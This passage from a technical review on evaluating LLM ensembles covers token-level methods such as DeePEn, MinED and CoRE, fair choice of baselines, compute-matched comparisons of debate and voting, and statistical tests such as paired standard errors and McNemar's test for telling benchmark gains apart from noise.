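The last adjustment is only approximate, and Huang and colleagues tuned its step size on development questions. On the MMLU development questions, the gain ranged from 1.31 to 2.42 points depending on the step size.

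Xu and colleagues learn a mapping from one model's vocabulary to another's, using the tokens they share as a guide. They also leave a model out of a generation step if its highest-ranked token isn't among the top few of any other model, which limits the harm from a bad match between tokens.

MinED, which Huang and colleagues used for comparison, matches each token to the one in the main model's vocabulary that takes the fewest single-letter changes to reach, such as "get" to "gets". On a trivia question about which US state has the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum, the main model's first choice was "M" and the second model's was "Mass". MinED turned "Mass" into "ass", which ranked first after averaging, so the ensemble answered "assachusetts". On another question, MinED turned "Sun" into "un", and the ensemble answered "unmasked" instead of *Sunset Boulevard*.

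Such errors have many more chances to occur in a long solution. On GSM8K, where the models write out their working, a two-member MinED ensemble scored 18.50%, 35.4 points below the best member's 53.90%. Huang and colleagues attribute MinED's poor results to broken words of this kind. But a four-member MinED ensemble gained 2.66 points on the same test. Perhaps a badly matched token is less likely to be chosen when it has a quarter of the weight instead of half.

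Tests with single-letter answers don't reveal problems caused by mismatched vocabularies, because "A" and "B" are tokens in practically every vocabulary. A good result on MMLU or PIQA is therefore little evidence that a token-level method can write a coherent paragraph. This applies to the two-member MinED ensemble, which gained 2.83 points on PIQA, slightly more than DeePEn did.

Better alignment doesn't fully solve this, because the ensemble can still pick a fragment that disrupts one member, such as "So" when that member has "Sofia" as a single token. Yun and colleagues also tested UniTE on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, where it scored 59.6% and its best member scored 74.8%. When they averaged only where no member was mid-word and the members disagreed, the ensemble scored 77.6%.

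### Controls for a fair comparison

Lobodziec (2025), who reproduced GaC's main results in a master's thesis, complains that ensemble research has no standard way of testing. Researchers can still make their own comparisons fair by running every member and every ensemble themselves in the same environment, as Yu and colleagues did, instead of copying published scores. If Huang and colleagues had used Meta's published PIQA score for LLaMA-2-13B, their ensembles would have appeared to lose to a single model.

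The members and the ensemble need to be tested with the same questions, prompt, solved examples and marking script. The paper also needs to specify whether the script scored the likelihood of the answer letters, the likelihood of the full answer text, or written answers. Where the two likelihood methods give very different results for the members, as on PIQA, the ensemble's gain is worth reporting under both.

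To control for position bias, the tester can rotate the options so that each appears once in every position. This takes two runs on PIQA and four on MMLU, and the best member needs the same rotations as the ensemble. Four runs of one model take about as much compute as one run of four similar models, so the best member's four rotated runs are also a fair baseline for a four-member vote. Questions with options such as "all of the above" or "both A and C" must keep their original order or be reworded.

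For written answers, the paper should report how many were right, wrong, refused and unreadable, for each member and for the ensemble. If the best member gave no readable answer to most of the questions that it failed and the ensemble got right, a better prompt or a more tolerant marking script may achieve the same gain. Publishing the raw outputs lets other researchers mark them again with a different script.

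## Choosing what to compare the ensemble with

Even when researchers mark every answer the same way, the size of an ensemble's gain depends on which score they compare it with. An ensemble can score three points above its average member and more than a point below its best one. Zeng and colleagues report such a case in their tests of CoRE, an add-on for token-level ensembles. CoRE gives a token less weight when a member's probability for it is far from the average, because a large difference often means that the system has matched the wrong tokens. It also gives more weight to members that are confident and close to the others. With CoRE, a three-member ensemble using MinED, which matches tokens by spelling, scored 69.77% on MMLU.

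| Comparison | Score | Ensemble's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three members | 66.52% | +3.25 |
| The same ensemble without CoRE | 66.66% | +3.11 |
| Best member (InternLM2.5-7B) | 71.27% | −1.50 |

The average member is the weakest comparison, because anyone who can measure the members can use the best one. Comparing two ensemble methods helps people who have already decided to use an ensemble, but both methods may do worse than a single model. Comparing the ensemble with its best member shows whether combining the models was worthwhile, and in this case it wasn't.

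Comparing the ensemble with its best member is fairer if researchers choose both that member and the ensemble's settings using questions outside the test set, since a user would have to choose before seeing the real questions. The comparison is most demanding if they also give that member as much computation as the ensemble, for instance by voting over several of its answers.

### DeePEn and CoRE against different comparisons

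Huang and colleagues mostly compared DeePEn with the ensemble's best member. Used without voting, DeePEn beat that member in all 18 comparisons, by 1.00 to 3.34 points. The table shows other comparisons from their results, using the four-member version of DeePEn that weights members by accuracy. LLM-Blender here means a ranking model that picks one member's complete answer. The last column uses a plain vote, except for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where it uses the answer most similar to the others.

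| Benchmark | Lead over LLM-Blender | Lead over the best member | Lead over a vote or the most similar answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +3.81 | +2.00 | +0.37 |
| ARC-Challenge | +8.12 | +3.34 | +0.74 |
| GSM8K | +12.88 | +2.35 | −6.90 |
| PIQA | +7.43 | +2.44 | +1.77 |
| TriviaQA | +7.89 | +1.44 | +1.44 |
| Natural Questions | +7.59 | +3.10 | +1.49 |

DeePEn compares most favourably with LLM-Blender because LLM-Blender's ranking model, which Huang and colleagues did not retrain for these tests, scored below the best single model in the ensemble on all six benchmarks. Compared with a plain vote of the same four models, DeePEn scores less than a point higher on the two examinations and clearly lower on GSM8K. Adding a vote to DeePEn raised its GSM8K score from 56.25% to 65.25%.

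Huang and colleagues also picked the members separately for each benchmark from a pool of six models. Yi-6B was the best member on MMLU and PIQA, LLaMA-2-13B on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, InternLM-20B on ARC-Challenge and Skywork-13B on GSM8K. A user with a mixture of questions can't do this without knowing which benchmark each question resembles. Mistral-7B was the best single model across all six benchmarks, averaging 58.2%. Using the best member on each benchmark averages 62.0%, and DeePEn averages 64.5%. DeePEn beats the best fixed model by 6.2 points, but 3.8 of these come from picking the right model for each benchmark.

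The main DeePEn results don't compare the ensemble with its best member given extra computation, but comparing it with a larger single model is a rough substitute. On GSM8K, DeePEn scored 56.25% with four models totaling about 53 billion parameters, while LLaMA-2-70B alone scored 63.84%. On PIQA, DeePEn scored 78.59% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 71.27%, though scoring by answer letter probably lowered LLaMA 2's result.

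Zeng and colleagues mainly report how much CoRE improves four existing methods: MinED, UniTE, GaC and EVA (the vocabulary mapping of Xu and colleagues). The average improvement is 1.3 points with two members and 2.8 with three. They tested each method with both numbers of members, which makes eight ensembles with CoRE on each benchmark. Comparing these with the best member gives a different impression:

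| Benchmark | Best member | Best ensemble without CoRE | Best ensemble with CoRE | CoRE ensembles above the best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.69 | 83.02 | 84.00 | 6 of 8 |
| PIQA | 86.91 | 87.81 | 87.81 | 5 of 8 |
| SAMSum (summaries, scored by word overlap) | 50.05 | 48.16 | 50.27 | 1 of 8 |
| TriviaQA | 72.13 | 73.67 | 73.97 | 8 of 8 |
| Natural Questions | 28.92 | 30.00 | 30.39 | 8 of 8 |
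| MMLU | 71.27 | 71.07 | 70.91 | 0 of 8 |

All 16 MMLU ensembles, with and without CoRE, scored between 66.66% and 71.07%, below InternLM2.5-7B alone. Across the six benchmarks, CoRE raised the number of ensembles that beat their best member from 11 of 48 to 28 of 48, but much of the improvement came from recovering accuracy that ensembling had lost. The largest improvement was 13.22 points on TriviaQA, where a three-member MinED ensemble rose from 59.63% to 72.85%. Its best member, OpenChat-3.5, scored 72.13% alone, so the ensemble beat it by only 0.72 points.

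### Two large gains on MMLU-Pro

Most gains over the best member on these benchmarks are a few points, but two papers report gains of more than ten on MMLU-Pro. Cohen, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *DFPE*, combined ten open-weight models of up to 9 billion parameters and reported 71.4%, which is 17.1 points above the best of them. DFPE builds a separate ensemble for each subject:

1. Each model answers a set of validation questions, and a small embedding model turns every response into a list of numbers. The average of these lists is the model's "fingerprint".
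2. A clustering program groups models with similar fingerprints.
3. The system removes models whose validation accuracy falls below a cut-off, normally the lowest 5%.
4. It keeps the most accurate model from each group.
5. The remaining models vote, with weights that grow with their validation accuracy $a$:

$$w = e^{5a}.$$

A model with 70% accuracy gets about 1.65 times the weight of one with 60%. In this configuration the system keeps nine of the ten models on average, so it should behave much like an ordinary vote weighted by accuracy. The two give similar results on MMLU but very different results on MMLU-Pro. The last row gives the scores GPT-4o got with written reasoning in Wang and colleagues' tests.

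| System | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 70.8% | 54.3% | 16.5 |
| Majority vote | 72.4% | 55.7% | 16.7 |
| Vote weighted by overall accuracy | 73.1% | 58.2% | 14.9 |
| DFPE | 73.5% | 71.4% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o alone | 88.7% | 72.6% | 16.1 |

Every system except DFPE loses about 15 points or more on the harder test, MMLU-Pro. DFPE would have to be 15 points worse than GPT-4o on MMLU but almost level with it on MMLU-Pro. It would also have to get about 1,600 more questions right than the accuracy-weighted vote, although both use the same pool of models.

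Cohen and colleagues suggest that diverse ensembles help more on difficult tests, where single models fail more often. AGIEval doesn't fit this explanation, because the best single model scored only 50.2% there, lower than on MMLU-Pro, yet DFPE gained just 4.4 points. The researchers tested the effect of removing each step only on MMLU, where it lowered the score by between 0.4 and 1.1 points, so the paper doesn't account for the extra 13 points on MMLU-Pro. A difference in how they ran or marked the systems seems more likely than a real gain of this size, and other researchers should reproduce the result before relying on it.

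Some members' scores are also odd. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.76%, less than the 66.05% of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. Yun and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B at 74.88% on MMLU-Redux when it wrote out its reasoning. The two benchmarks' questions are not identical, but the difference suggests that a better prompt for one member might achieve as much as the whole ensemble.

Cohen and colleagues also list eight rival methods on MMLU, with scores from 69.1% to 72.2%. A plain majority vote of their own ten models scored 72.4%, higher than all eight. DeePEn is listed at 71.2%, but its highest MMLU score in Huang and colleagues' main comparison was 65.25%, so the ensemble members must have been different. Readers can't tell from the list which method combines models best without knowing which models each method combined.

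The other large gain is for ModelSwitch, which scored 63.2% on 500 randomly chosen MMLU-Pro questions, 10.2 points above the best single model, in *Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?* (Chen, Xun and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 conference version reports the same result. ModelSwitch queries the strongest model several times. If all its answers agree, ModelSwitch returns that answer and stops. Otherwise it queries the next model, and at the end it takes a weighted vote of all the answers. For the MMLU-Pro result, it could query GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku up to five times each.

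The best single model's 53% comes from one answer, so the 10.2 points combine the effect of adding models with the effect of using up to 15 answers instead of one. Results on MathBench, a mathematics test, separate the two effects. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 72.7% with one answer and 75.3% with a vote over 16. ModelSwitch, using GPT-4o mini and Gemini with the same limit of 16 answers, scored 79.7%. That is 7.0 points above the single answer from Gemini, the better member, but 4.4 points above Gemini's 16-answer vote. Chen and colleagues say that the two-model version also beat its better member sampled repeatedly on MMLU-Pro, but they show the margin only in a chart.

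They compared ModelSwitch with several debate and merging systems too, and these scores changed between the two versions of the paper.

| System on MMLU-Pro | Models | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | GPT-4o mini | 45% | 47.6% |
| AgentVerse | GPT-4o mini | 38% | 44.8% |
| ChatEval | GPT-4o mini, Gemini | 43% | 44% |
| Debate between two models | GPT-4o mini, Gemini | 50.2% | 44% |
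| Mixture-of-Agents | GPT-4o mini, Gemini, Claude | 50.8% | 52.6% |
| ReConcile | GPT-4o mini, Gemini, Claude | – | 49.6% |
| ModelSwitch | GPT-4o mini, Gemini, Claude | 63.2% | 63.2% |

AgentVerse rose by 6.8 points and the two-model debate fell by 6.2, while the scores of ModelSwitch and the best single model stayed the same. An ensemble's lead over a rival evidently depends a good deal on how the researchers set up the rival. ModelSwitch still leads the best of these systems by 10.6 points, more than any of the changes.

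Chen and colleagues take the rival methods' failure to reach the best single model's 53% on MMLU-Pro as a sign that interaction between models spreads errors. But debate and AgentVerse used only GPT-4o mini, and the best single model was probably Gemini 1.5 Flash. They mention a gap of more than ten points between these two models on MMLU-Pro, and ModelSwitch gives Gemini's votes 1.5 times the usual weight there. If GPT-4o mini alone scored below 43%, debate improved on it by more than four points, to 47.6%.

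### Choosing the ensemble on the test questions

Chen and colleagues set part of the weights in ModelSwitch by hand for each benchmark, at 1, 1.5 or 2, according to the models' earlier performance. They don't say which questions they used to measure that performance. If they used the test questions, the ensemble had an advantage that it would not have on new questions.

*BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such an advantage can be. It tested 21 models on 359 multiple-choice questions about bioengineering and computed the majority vote of every possible group of three, five or seven models, for a total of 137,959 ensembles.

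| System | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 90.0% | 323 |
| Three most accurate models | 90.0% | 323 |
| Five most accurate models | 91.1% | 327 |
| Best group of five found by the search | 92.5% | 332 |

The best group of five answered nine more questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but five of those nine came from searching through the possible groups. One member, the very small Qwen-3.5-0.8B, may have had useful knowledge that the others lacked, or the pattern of its errors may have happened to suit the group on these 359 questions. Ye and colleagues warn that the 92.5% is not an estimate of performance on unseen questions, and recommend choosing and testing ensembles on different questions.

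The more ensembles a researcher tries, the higher the best score will be by luck alone. If 100 unrelated systems each had a true accuracy of 90%, the luckiest would score about 94% on a sample of 359 questions. The effect is smaller for real ensembles, because they share members and so make many of the same errors, but *BioEVAL*'s search covered over 100,000 systems.

Selection also favours the best single model, since the highest of 21 scores is partly luck as well. But choosing one model from 21 leaves much less room for luck than choosing one group of five from 20,349. A fair procedure gives both sides separate questions:

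1. Split the questions at random into two halves.
2. On one half, choose the ensemble's members, weights, prompts and cut-offs. Choose the best single model and its prompt on the same half.
3. Compare the two on the other half.
4. Swap the halves, repeat the procedure and average the results.

Huang and colleagues used separate development questions to choose DeePEn's main model and set its weights. DFPE also uses a validation set, but MMLU's has only 1,540 questions, about 27 per subject, so each model's measured accuracy in a subject is imprecise. Cohen and colleagues compared DFPE with the model that scored highest on the test questions, which is slightly harder to beat than a model chosen in advance.

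Testing a router on questions left out of its training isn't always enough. Routers are often trained on one part of a benchmark and tested on another, so they can gain just by recognizing which benchmark a question belongs to. This is easy when one benchmark contains trivia questions and another contains school mathematics problems. In the DeePEn results, a router that sent every question to the best member for its benchmark would average 62.0% over the six tests, 3.8 points above Mistral-7B, even if it could not tell an easy question from a hard one. The gain would be real for users who ask exactly these kinds of question, but it might disappear for others. Testing the router on a benchmark left entirely out of its training shows whether it has learned anything more general.

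### Giving a single model the same computation

An ensemble of nine answers uses far more computation than one answer. An equal-compute comparison gives the single model the same amount, most simply through self-consistency with nine samples. This matters especially for debate, because early studies found that debate beat single answers, but later studies that allowed equal computation often found that voting did as well as debate.

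Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran the comparison on 23 open-weight models. In their standard debate, three copies of one model each answer the question and revise their answer twice, producing nine answers. The control is a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model. They also gave the debaters personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles. The table shows average accuracy on 100 questions per test.

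| Test | One answer | Debate | Vote of nine answers | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% | 75.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% | 73.9% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% | 90.0% |

On MMLU, debate beat a single answer by 6.6 points, but the vote beat it by 6.9 points without any discussion. On CommonsenseQA the vote was clearly better than the debate, and on the other three tests the two could not be distinguished.

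Producing nine answers doesn't always take the same amount of computation. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total as the vote and took 1.6 times as long, although it wrote about the same amount of text, because the debaters have to read each other's answers. With an equal amount of computation, the single model could have produced more than nine answers. Elapsed time can also understate the computation when several models run at once. Cohen and colleagues say that DFPE with nine models takes 2.7 times as long as one model, but the total computation is still roughly that of nine models.

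An equal-cost test can also be unfair to the ensemble. In Ferreira and colleagues' first runs, some debates grew longer than the models' software could handle, and the system silently dropped part of the text. Debate appeared to be 1.8 points worse than the vote, but the two were level after the researchers fixed the problem.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, similarly found with five copies of one model that voting accounted for most of the gains usually credited to debate. The table compares a single answer, a vote over the five initial answers, and a vote after two rounds of debate in which every debater saw all the others' answers.

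| Test | Qwen2.5-7B: one answer | Vote | Debate | Llama 3.1 8B: one answer | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, professional medicine | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 74.4% | 82.0% | 78.7% |
| MMLU, formal logic | 49.1% | 54.0% | 55.6% | 37.9% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| HellaSwag | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 62.7% | 69.3% | 67.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5% | 83.0% | 85.7% | 67.7% | 78.0% | 72.7% |
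| GSM8K | 87.1% | 94.0% | 88.7% | 73.9% | 87.3% | 79.3% |
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 99.0% | 76.0% | 73.2% | 89.0% | 82.0% |

Voting over five answers from Llama 3.1 8B raised its score by 7 to 14 points on the four exam and commonsense tests. Many published gains from combining different models are smaller, so a single answer from the ensemble's best model is a weak comparison.

The advantage of voting over debate is less consistent. Voting had the higher average score across all the tests with both models, but with Qwen this lead came from mathematics. On the four examination and commonsense tests, debate with Qwen scored at least as well as voting. These tests are small, so a lead of one or two points may come from only a few questions. Debate also used 15 answers while the vote used five, so a vote over 15 might have closed the gap.

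Their single-answer score for Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, 75.7%, is suspiciously low. It is 11 points below the score of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and a vote raised it to 94.3%. A problem with the form or length of the answers seems more likely than a real weakness in arithmetic, so the gain of nearly 19 points probably overstates what the vote contributed. Such cases are easy to find by comparing a model's single-answer score with those of smaller models in the same family.

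Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of why debate adds so little. In their model, a debater treats every answer it sees as one more vote for that answer and adjusts its beliefs accordingly. If $p_t$ is its probability of giving the right answer after round $t$, then on average

$$E[p_t \mid \text{earlier rounds}] = p_{t-1}.$$

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. If each debater is right 60% of the time, about 60% of the answers they read will also be right, so reading them moves a debater towards the truth on some questions and away from it on others, with no change on average. But the answers do become more alike. On a two-option question, a vote over five independent answers with 60% accuracy is right 68% of the time. If a debate first brings all five into complete agreement without changing their average accuracy, the vote is right only 60% of the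 time.

The model leaves out the main argument for debate, that a debater may recognize better reasoning and not just count answers. Ferreira and colleagues found some evidence of this. In ten teams of different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the debaters first read each other's answers, and corrections outnumbered new errors. Further rounds brought no improvement. Debate can therefore correct errors, but a vote over more independent answers corrected at least as many when the total number of answers was the same.

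### Mixing models or resampling the best one

Sampling one model repeatedly is also the natural control for ensembles of different models. In Mixture-of-Agents, several models propose answers and another model merges them, sometimes over several layers. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the different models with repeated samples from one strong model. According to Cohen and colleagues' summary, this can work better than a mixture when one model is much stronger than the others. This is partly because, with a fixed budget, every answer from a weaker model replaces one from the best model.

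Cohen and colleagues list this resampling method at 69.1% on MMLU, below the 70.8% that their best member scored with a single answer. They probably didn't resample that member, so the score doesn't show that mixing models works better.

The best argument for mixing is that resampling can't correct an error that a model usually makes. Chen and colleagues give an example with three options, of which A is correct. One model chooses A 40% of the time and B 60%, while the other chooses A 40% of the time and C 60%. With enough samples, a vote by either model alone is always wrong. If both models contribute the same number of answers, A gets 40% of the votes and B and C get 30% each, so A wins. Mixing can't help in this way on two-option tests, which have only one wrong answer per question.

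Their experiments suggest that such cases occur in practice. On the MATH benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 79.8% with a vote over 512 answers, while Gemini and GPT-4o mini together reached 81% with 35. On MathBench, Gemma-2-9B reached 73.7% with 512 answers, while Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B together reached 75% with 48. These gains amount to only about six questions on MATH and four on MathBench. But resampling had largely stopped helping by then, so adding a second model was a much more efficient way to improve. The mixed pair also did better when a separate model scored the answers and the system returned the highest-scoring one. With 16 answers, it reached 84% on both tests, compared with 82% and 81.3% for the best single model.

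Adding more models did not keep improving the scores. With the limit held at 16 answers, going from two models to six raised the MathBench score only from 79.7% to 80.0%. On DATE, a test of reasoning about dates, the score fell from 78.6% to 76.4%. The three additional open-weight models were considerably weaker than the first three.

An ensemble can also be compared with a larger single model. Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B together scored 69% on MathBench with seven answers per question, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 68.7% with one. If the answers are equally long, seven from models of this size need about as much computation as one from the 70B model, so the pair had no clear advantage. The pair may still suit someone whose hardware can't run the larger model.

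Using different personas is an easier way to vary an ensemble, but the evidence for it is mixed. Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B the roles of doctor, psychologist, mathematician and programmer. On MMLU's professional medicine questions, the vote's accuracy rose from 79.4% to 82.4%, and debate reached up to 84.2%. Ferreira and colleagues found that personas lowered the accuracy of debates, but they used eccentric characters unrelated to the subject. The effect of personas may therefore depend on whether they are relevant to the questions.

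Ferreira and colleagues compared debates in 80 three-member teams of different models with votes over nine answers from the same members. The votes averaged 89.4% and the debates 88.4%. Because both systems used the same mixture of models, this result is evidence against debating but doesn't show whether mixing models helps. Testing that requires a third system that uses nine answers from the best member alone.

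Nine answers are not always the best use of that member's budget, since voting can also lower accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question 30% of the time, one wrong answer 50% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A vote over nine answers is right only about 24% of the time. GPQA Diamond may contain many questions like this, because it includes only questions that most skilled non-experts got wrong. On such a test, a nine-answer vote could be a weaker baseline than a single answer, and an ensemble could beat it without being worth using. The researchers therefore need to try several uses of the best member's budget, such as one answer, several votes or longer reasoning, and choose among them on the questions set aside for setting up the ensemble.

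## Checking whether the gain is larger than noise

Even in a fair comparison, an ensemble can beat its best member just because the test happened to include a few questions that suited it. The best member might have scored higher on a different set of similar questions. Statistics can show how large a gain luck alone would typically produce.

### A benchmark as a sample of questions

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of questions that its makers could equally well have asked. This is an idealization, since the students who compiled MMLU took practice questions they found online, but any conclusion that goes beyond the test itself needs some such assumption. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) gives the exception of a driving test whose questions are all public, where only those questions matter. GPQA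 Diamond does need the assumption, because hardly anyone cares about its 198 questions for their own sake.

The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the system's accuracy on the larger set. For a score $p$ on $n$ right-or-wrong questions, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A system that scores 70% has a standard error of 3.3 points on GPQA Diamond and 0.4 points on MMLU's 14,042 questions. The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true accuracy for about 95% of samples.

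This interval is too narrow on small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests of 100 questions and found that the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a system answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that most statistics software includes. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

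### Counting rescued and damaged questions

It is tempting to compute an interval for each system and dismiss the gain if the two overlap. This wastes information, because both systems answered the same questions and tend to find the same ones hard. Miller instead takes the difference $d_i$ between the two marks on each question and computes the standard error of its average:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{gain}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_i (d_i - \bar{d})^2}.$$

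With right-or-wrong marking, $d_i$ is 1 for a rescued question, −1 for a damaged one and 0 for all others. If the ensemble rescues $b$ questions and damages $c$, the squares of the differences add up to $b + c$ and their average is $(b-c)/n$. Replacing $n-1$ with $n$, which makes no visible difference here, gives

$$\text{SE}_{\text{gain}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

The table applies this to two invented results.

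| | GPQA Diamond | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 198 | 14,042 |
| Rescued | 12 | 1,000 |
| Damaged | 6 | 800 |
| Gain | +3.0 points | +1.4 points |
| Standard error | 2.1 points | 0.3 points |
| 95% interval | −1.1 to +7.2 | +0.8 to +2.0 |
| McNemar p-value | 0.24 | 0.000002 |

The smaller gain is much better established. If the GPQA scores were around 70% and the researcher treated them as independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 4.5 points, more than twice the correct value.

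Papers rarely report $b$ and $c$. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of the difference between two scores is usually close to the standard error of one score. In the two invented cases, with scores of 70%, this rule would give standard errors of 3.3 and 0.4 points, somewhat more than the true values. The rule will often overestimate the error for ensembles, because an ensemble shares a member with the system it is compared with and so agrees with it more often than an unrelated model would.

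By this rule, DeePEn's 2.44-point gain on PIQA is about two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. Its 0.37-point lead over a plain vote on MMLU is less than one standard error, even if Huang and colleagues used the full test. ModelSwitch's 10.2-point gain on 500 MMLU-Pro questions is more than four standard errors, so any doubts about it must concern the comparison rather than the number of questions.

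### McNemar's test

The statistician Quinn McNemar pointed out in 1947 that only the cases where two paired results differ can show which is better. In the GPQA example, 18 answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. If the ensemble and its best member were equally good, each change would be as likely to be a rescue as a damage, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact test computes the probability that 18 tosses split at least as unevenly as 12 to 6:

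$$p = 2 \times P(\text{at least 12 heads in 18 tosses}) = 0.24.$$

If the two systems were equally good, a gap this large would appear about a quarter of the time (p = 0.24). The p-value is not the probability that the ensemble is no better, and it doesn't show that there is no gain. The data are compatible with a true gain of zero or of 7 points.

The factor of 2 counts results in both directions. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) omits the factor because it tests only whether compressing a model has harmed it. An ensemble can easily score below its best member, so the two-sided test is safer. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, computes the two-sided test with a single standard Python function.

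For large counts, a simpler calculation is accurate enough:

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

A $z$ above 1.96 or below −1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the MMLU example, $z$ is 4.7.

The same gain can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many answers changed. Each of these results is a gain of six questions on GPQA Diamond:

| Rescued | Damaged | Gain | Standard error | Exact p-value |
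|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | +3.0 | 1.2 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 6 | +3.0 | 2.1 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 24 | +3.0 | 3.7 | 0.50 |

The first row also gives a limit that readers can use if they know only the two scores. A lead of $D$ questions has its lowest possible p-value, $2^{1-D}$, when the ensemble answers correctly every question that the baseline did. This is 0.06 for five questions and 0.03 for six, so a lead of fewer than six questions can never be significant at the 0.05 level. On MathBench, pairing Gemma with Llama beats resampling Gemma 512 times by about four questions, which is below this limit. On MATH it leads by about six, which would be significant only if the mixed pair answered correctly every question that the resampled model did.

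### When "MMLU" means 126 questions

Many papers use far fewer than MMLU's 14,042 questions, especially papers on debate, which is expensive to run. Choi and colleagues use only two MMLU subjects, professional medicine (272 questions) and formal logic (126), and 300 questions each from HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA and GSM8K.

Formal logic has 126 questions, so each is worth 0.8 points, and a score of 54% has a standard error of 4.4 points. With Qwen2.5-7B, debate scored 55.6% and voting scored 54.0%, a difference of two questions, so the p-value is at least 0.5. With Llama 3.1 8B, voting gained 13.7 points over a single answer, or about 17 questions, which would be significant if no more than about 65 answers changed.

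In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways for three debating copies of Llama 3 to settle on an answer. They used 375 questions from MMLU, 374 from MMLU-Pro and 250 from GPQA, aiming for a margin of error of 5 points. With the 8B model, requiring consensus beat voting by an average of 2.8 points on these tests. The 5-point margin applies to a single score, not to the difference between two, so it doesn't settle whether 2.8 points is noise. With the 70B model, the average advantage was only 0.7 points, and voting was ahead on MMLU. These results are weak support for their general advice to use consensus for knowledge questions.

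### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that each question provides separate evidence. If several questions concern the same passage or fact, an ensemble that rescues one will probably rescue the others. Miller's correction first adds up the differences within each group $g$:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{grouped}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g \Big(\sum_{i \in g} (d_i - \bar{d})\Big)^2}.$$

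On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, correcting for the grouping of questions tripled the standard error of a single score. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the corrected standard error was 1.9 times the uncorrected one. Bowyer and colleagues warn that even corrected standard errors are too small when there are few groups.

SimpleQA's 119 questions on the founding of Colombian municipalities may well form such a group, and each of CommonsenseQA's sets of three questions about related concepts may too. The correction can also reduce the error. In a WinoGrande pair, a model that ignores the one word that differs between the two sentences gets exactly one of them right, so its errors partly cancel within the pair.

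Repeated attempts at one question also form a group. Kaesberg and colleagues ran each of 375 questions three times, but the sample is still 375 questions, not 1,125. Similarly, asking each MMLU question with four rotations of its options doesn't make the benchmark four times as large.

### Variation between runs

Some of the noise comes from the models. If a system answers each question $K$ times and its marks are averaged, the variance of its score is

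$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{questions}} + \frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{K}\right),$$

where $V_{\text{questions}}$ reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty for the system and $V_{\text{answers}}$ how much its marks vary on the same question.

Results vary even when the model always picks the most probable token. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total can depend on the order of addition, which can vary with the hardware and the other requests being processed. When Kübler and colleagues reran the same command on about 25,000 questions, 1.3% of the marks changed. Switching hardware or software changed up to 2.8% of them. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found that 1.2% to 2.3% of marks changed on reworded GSM8K problems, about equally in both directions. At a rate of 1.3%, two or three marks would change on GPQA Diamond, which typically moves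 the score by 0.8 points.

Systems that sample their answers vary more. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), the best reasoning strategy beat its closest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs.

Some papers run a system several times and report the spread of its scores as the error. This leaves out the variation that comes from the choice of test questions, because every run uses the same ones. Wang gives the example of two models that always repeat their answers on 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. The spread between runs is zero, but the two-question lead means nothing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) likewise treats such error bars as lower bounds, and adds that the usual error bars also ignore prompt wording and the choice of model that marks the answers. The paired standard error from one run of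 each system includes variation from both the choice of questions and the systems' answers, but not from prompt wording or the choice of marking model.

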